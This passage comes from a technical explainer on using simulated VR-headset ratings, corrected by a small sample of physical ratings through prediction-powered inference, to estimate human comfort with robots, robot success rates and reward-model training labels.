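and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of that variance. Take 50 physical ratings, a standard deviation of 1 in both settings, and so many simulated ratings that the first term vanishes. The physical ratings alone give a margin of 1.96 × √(1/50), or 0.28. If people's ratings in the two settings have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the margin falls to 1.96 × √(0.4/50), or about 0.18. Without the headset, the company would need 125 physical ratings to do as well. With 500 simulated ratings instead of an unlimited number,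 the margin is 0.20.

At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1, the same as for the physical ratings, so the headset adds nothing. Below that, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight λ:

estimate = mean physical rating + λ × (mean of N simulated ratings − mean of n paired simulated ratings)

With a weight of 0, the estimate leaves out the headset judgments, and with a weight of 1, it is the plain version. The best weight is Cov(P, S)/((1 + n/N) × Var(S)). When the spread is equal in both settings and N is very large, the best weight is the correlation r, and the variance of the estimate becomes Var(P) × (1 − r²)/n.

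| Correlation | Margin, 50 physical ratings alone | Margin, plain version | Margin, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning how many physical ratings a study needs. The number falls by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between simulated and physical ratings. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number by about 64%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about 25%.

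The break-even correlation of 0.5 applies only if ratings vary equally in both settings. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the plain version is less precise than using physical data alone whenever the variance of the simulated ratings is more than twice their covariance with the physical ratings. If the headset doubles the standard deviation of the ratings, the plain version can't help at any correlation below 1. A tuned weight can still help because it also shrinks the exaggerated differences.

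The last column of the table assumes that the researchers know the best weight, but they have to estimate it from the same 50 people. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic promise intervals that always improve on the trusted data alone, but their mathematics supports this only for large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that for small samples of normally distributed ratings, the tuned version helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 people and 0.35 for 10. They also find that using the same people to set the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but raises the threshold for 50 people to 0.21.

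### Comparing two paths

A high correlation between headset and corridor ratings can be misleading if the company wants to compare paths. As Chen and colleagues point out, the relevant correlation is then between *differences*, or how well a person's headset rating of A minus B predicts the same difference in the corridor. Suppose three quarters of the variation in ratings comes from some people being nervous, or using high numbers, in every setting and for every path. The rest comes from people's reactions to the particular path, which have a correlation of only 0.2 between headset and corridor. The ratings of any one path then have a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting B from A removes each person's general level, and the correlation falls to 0.2. By the r² rule, the headset reduces the number of physical ratings needed by 64% for measuring average discomfort but by only 4% for measuring which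 path people prefer.

For preference labels, the method can estimate the share of people who choose A. Suppose that people split evenly between two paths and that their headset and corridor choices match 69% of the time, the rate at which headset and overhead-video choices matched in de Heuvel and colleagues' experiment. The correlation between headset and corridor choices is then 0.38. Fifty physical choices alone give a margin of error of 14 percentage points. With thousands of headset choices added, the margin is 15 points for the plain version of the method and 13 for the tuned version. The headset choices would therefore add very little precision, even though most people chose the same path in both settings.

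The method also works for finding limits, such as how close a robot can pass people. Suppose 80% of a large headset group would accept a robot passing at 1.2 metres. Among the people who judged both settings, 78% accept it in the headset and 90% in the corridor. Adding that 12-point difference to the large group's 80% gives a corrected share of 92%. Repeating this for other distances shows how much room the robot must leave for, say, 95% of people to accept it.

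### Robot success rates

Roboticists already use the method to measure how often a robot succeeds at a task. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They paired each physical trial with a simulated trial that had the same object in the same place. They then ran hundreds more simulations with other objects and scored each trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (success).

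| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of paired scores | Result with 60 physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to put a tomato on a plate | about 0.7 | Over 25% of physical trials saved |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
| General-purpose model, three easier positions | −0.05 | No saving |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variance formula suggests a larger saving, of roughly 40%. Part of the difference is probably because Badithela and colleagues used a stricter method that gives valid intervals even in small samples, whereas the formula relies on large ones.

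In the test with three easier positions, the physical robot scored 0.98 on average, so there was hardly any variation for the simulation to predict. Ratings of a path that almost everyone finds comfortable would also vary little, but a few physical ratings would then be precise enough without the simulation.

The method requires the extra simulations to represent the same situations as the physical trials, and this experiment only approximated that. In the test with four positions, the simulated robot scored 0.82 on the objects with physical counterparts and 0.77 on the extra ones. The formula therefore lowers the physical score of 0.825 to about 0.78. This correction is right if the extra objects are typical of those the robot will handle, but it introduces an error of about 0.05 if they are just harder.

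### When the measurement is a person's answer

People remember their first session, which can influence their second rating, whereas a robot arm's physical trial does not affect its simulated one. Suppose people really feel 0.8 points less discomfort in the physical corridor than in simulation, but move their second rating halfway towards their first. The paired sample then shows a difference of 0.4, and the correction removes only half of the error. Moving the second rating towards the first also raises their correlation, so the confidence interval narrows as the estimate gets worse. If the check on session order reveals this effect, the company should discard the second sessions and rely on the physical ratings from people who started in the corridor. Pairing ratings from different people would not help, because the ratings would be unrelated and the plain version's margin would grow to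 0.39.

People's inconsistency also limits how much simulation can reduce the number of physical ratings needed. Badithela and colleagues made their simulated scores steadier by averaging 20 runs around each starting position, but someone who rates the same virtual path 20 times will get bored or get used to it. If repeated ratings have a correlation of 0.7 within each setting, random variation alone limits the correlation between virtual and physical ratings to at most 0.7. Using the headset can then reduce the number of physical ratings needed by at most 49%.

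Choosing the physical sample is also harder with people than with objects. Badithela and colleagues' method selects the physical trials at random, but people can refuse to take part. If the company invites 50 of its headset participants to meet the robot and the nervous ones stay away, the correction will be based only on the bolder participants. Five ratings from each of ten people also don't count as 50 independent ratings, because one person's errors tend to go in the same direction.

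### Correcting a reward model

It is hard to tell from a reward model that its training labels are wrong, even when the errors are random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training data for two chatbot reward models. The models' average reward gap halved only once between a sixth and a third of the labels were swapped, and the accuracy of the models' choices did not track this decline.

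A small sample of physical labels can correct the training itself. The software first calculates the usual penalty for wrong predictions on all the headset labels. It then takes the pairs that people judged in both settings, subtracts their average penalty with the headset labels from their average penalty with the physical labels, and adds the difference to the first penalty.

Suppose that 45% of 1,000 people choose path A over B in the headset. Of 50 others who judge both settings, 44% choose A in the headset and 56% beside the robot. Adding this 12-point difference to the 45% gives a corrected share of 57%. The fitted reward for A minus that for B changes from −0.20 to +0.28, so the robot would now take path A. But if three people in ten change their answer between settings, the margin on the corrected share is about 15 percentage points, so the company can't be confident that most people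 prefer A.

Researchers have tested such corrections on language models and image generators, using labels from AI evaluators in place of headset labels. Nobody appears to have published a test with headset and physical labels.

In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for chatbot answers. People labelled 5% of the answer pairs, and a smaller model that agreed with people 74% of the time labelled the rest.

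| Training labels | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 66% |
| Both kinds, mixed without correction | 68% |
| Both kinds, unbiased correction | 71% |
| Both kinds, ABC-Align | 78% |

Frankel and colleagues prove that the error of an unbiased correction can't fall below a minimum that depends on the number of human labels, however many cheap labels there are. Similarly, in the example with 50 ratings, the plain version's margin never falls below 0.18. ABC-Align avoids this limit by accepting some bias when the cheap labels seem good. It also beat the other methods by 5 points when the cheap labels agreed with people only at chance level, so some of its advantage must come from something other than the information in those labels. A company that fears a consistent bias towards close passes may prefer the noisier, unbiased correction.

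Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trained a model to write summaries using an evaluator that favoured long ones. They corrected for this bias with trusted labels for 20% of the pairs. The trusted labels came from another language model standing in for people, and the same model judged the results. It preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries 74.6% of the time after correction, 71.8% when trusted and biased labels were mixed without correction, and 81.6% when all the labels were trusted. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image generators helped most when the labels being corrected disagreed most with people. That is encouraging for cases where judgments made in a headset are badly biased, provided that the physical sample covers the behaviour in question.

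### Behaviour outside the physical sample

Nobody can collect physical ratings of a dangerous drive, and a correction based on safe drives may not apply to it. In the earlier example of the heavy vehicle whose tremor the headset left out, physical scores were lower than headset scores by 0.6, 1.4 and 2.5 points at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre per second, an average of 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every headset score gives −4.0 at 2 metres per second and −6.5 at 1 metre per second, so the vehicle would still choose 2 metres per second, where the true score is −12.5.

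Fitting a straight line to the three differences works better. This gives a corrected score of about −8.8 at 2 metres per second, low enough that the vehicle would correctly choose 1 metre per second. But the line still underestimates the harm, and the company would be relying on it at speeds where it can't test the trend. The company could let people stand behind a barrier and feel the faster vehicle, which would at least reveal the tremor.

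A correction that is right on average can also be wrong for almost everyone. An average difference of −0.6 could mean that half of the people feel the same in both settings and the other half feel 1.2 points less discomfort in the corridor. Applying −0.6 to everybody would then understate the discomfort of the people whose feelings didn't change. The company can correct each group separately, such as forklift drivers and office staff, but each correction then relies on fewer people. Splitting 50 people into five groups raises the plain version's margin from 0.18 to 0.39 for each group. The same problem arises with separate corrections for narrow corridors, open halls and blind corners.

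Training also changes a robot's behaviour, so the finished robot behaves differently from the robots that people judged. Xia and colleagues give more weight to trusted labels for behaviour that resembles what the new system produces. In their summarisation test, this raised the corrected model's win rate only from 74.0% to 74.6%. Weighting also can't help if the physical sample contains nothing similar, for example if it includes only slow drives and the new system drives fast. *X4Val* (2026) addresses a related problem in robot testing, where engineers have physical results for older versions of a policy but only simulations of the newest. It trains a model on the older results to predict how the new version will perform in reality. The prediction depends on the new version failing in similar ways to the older ones.

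The company should therefore save some of its physical sessions for after training. Ratings from twenty people who meet the trained robot can give average discomfort to within about 0.44 points, without any headset data. If these people are clearly less comfortable than the corrected model predicted, the company can have people judge the same drives in the headset, add both sets of judgments to the paired sample, and train the robot again. The retrained robot will drive differently too, so it needs its own physical check.
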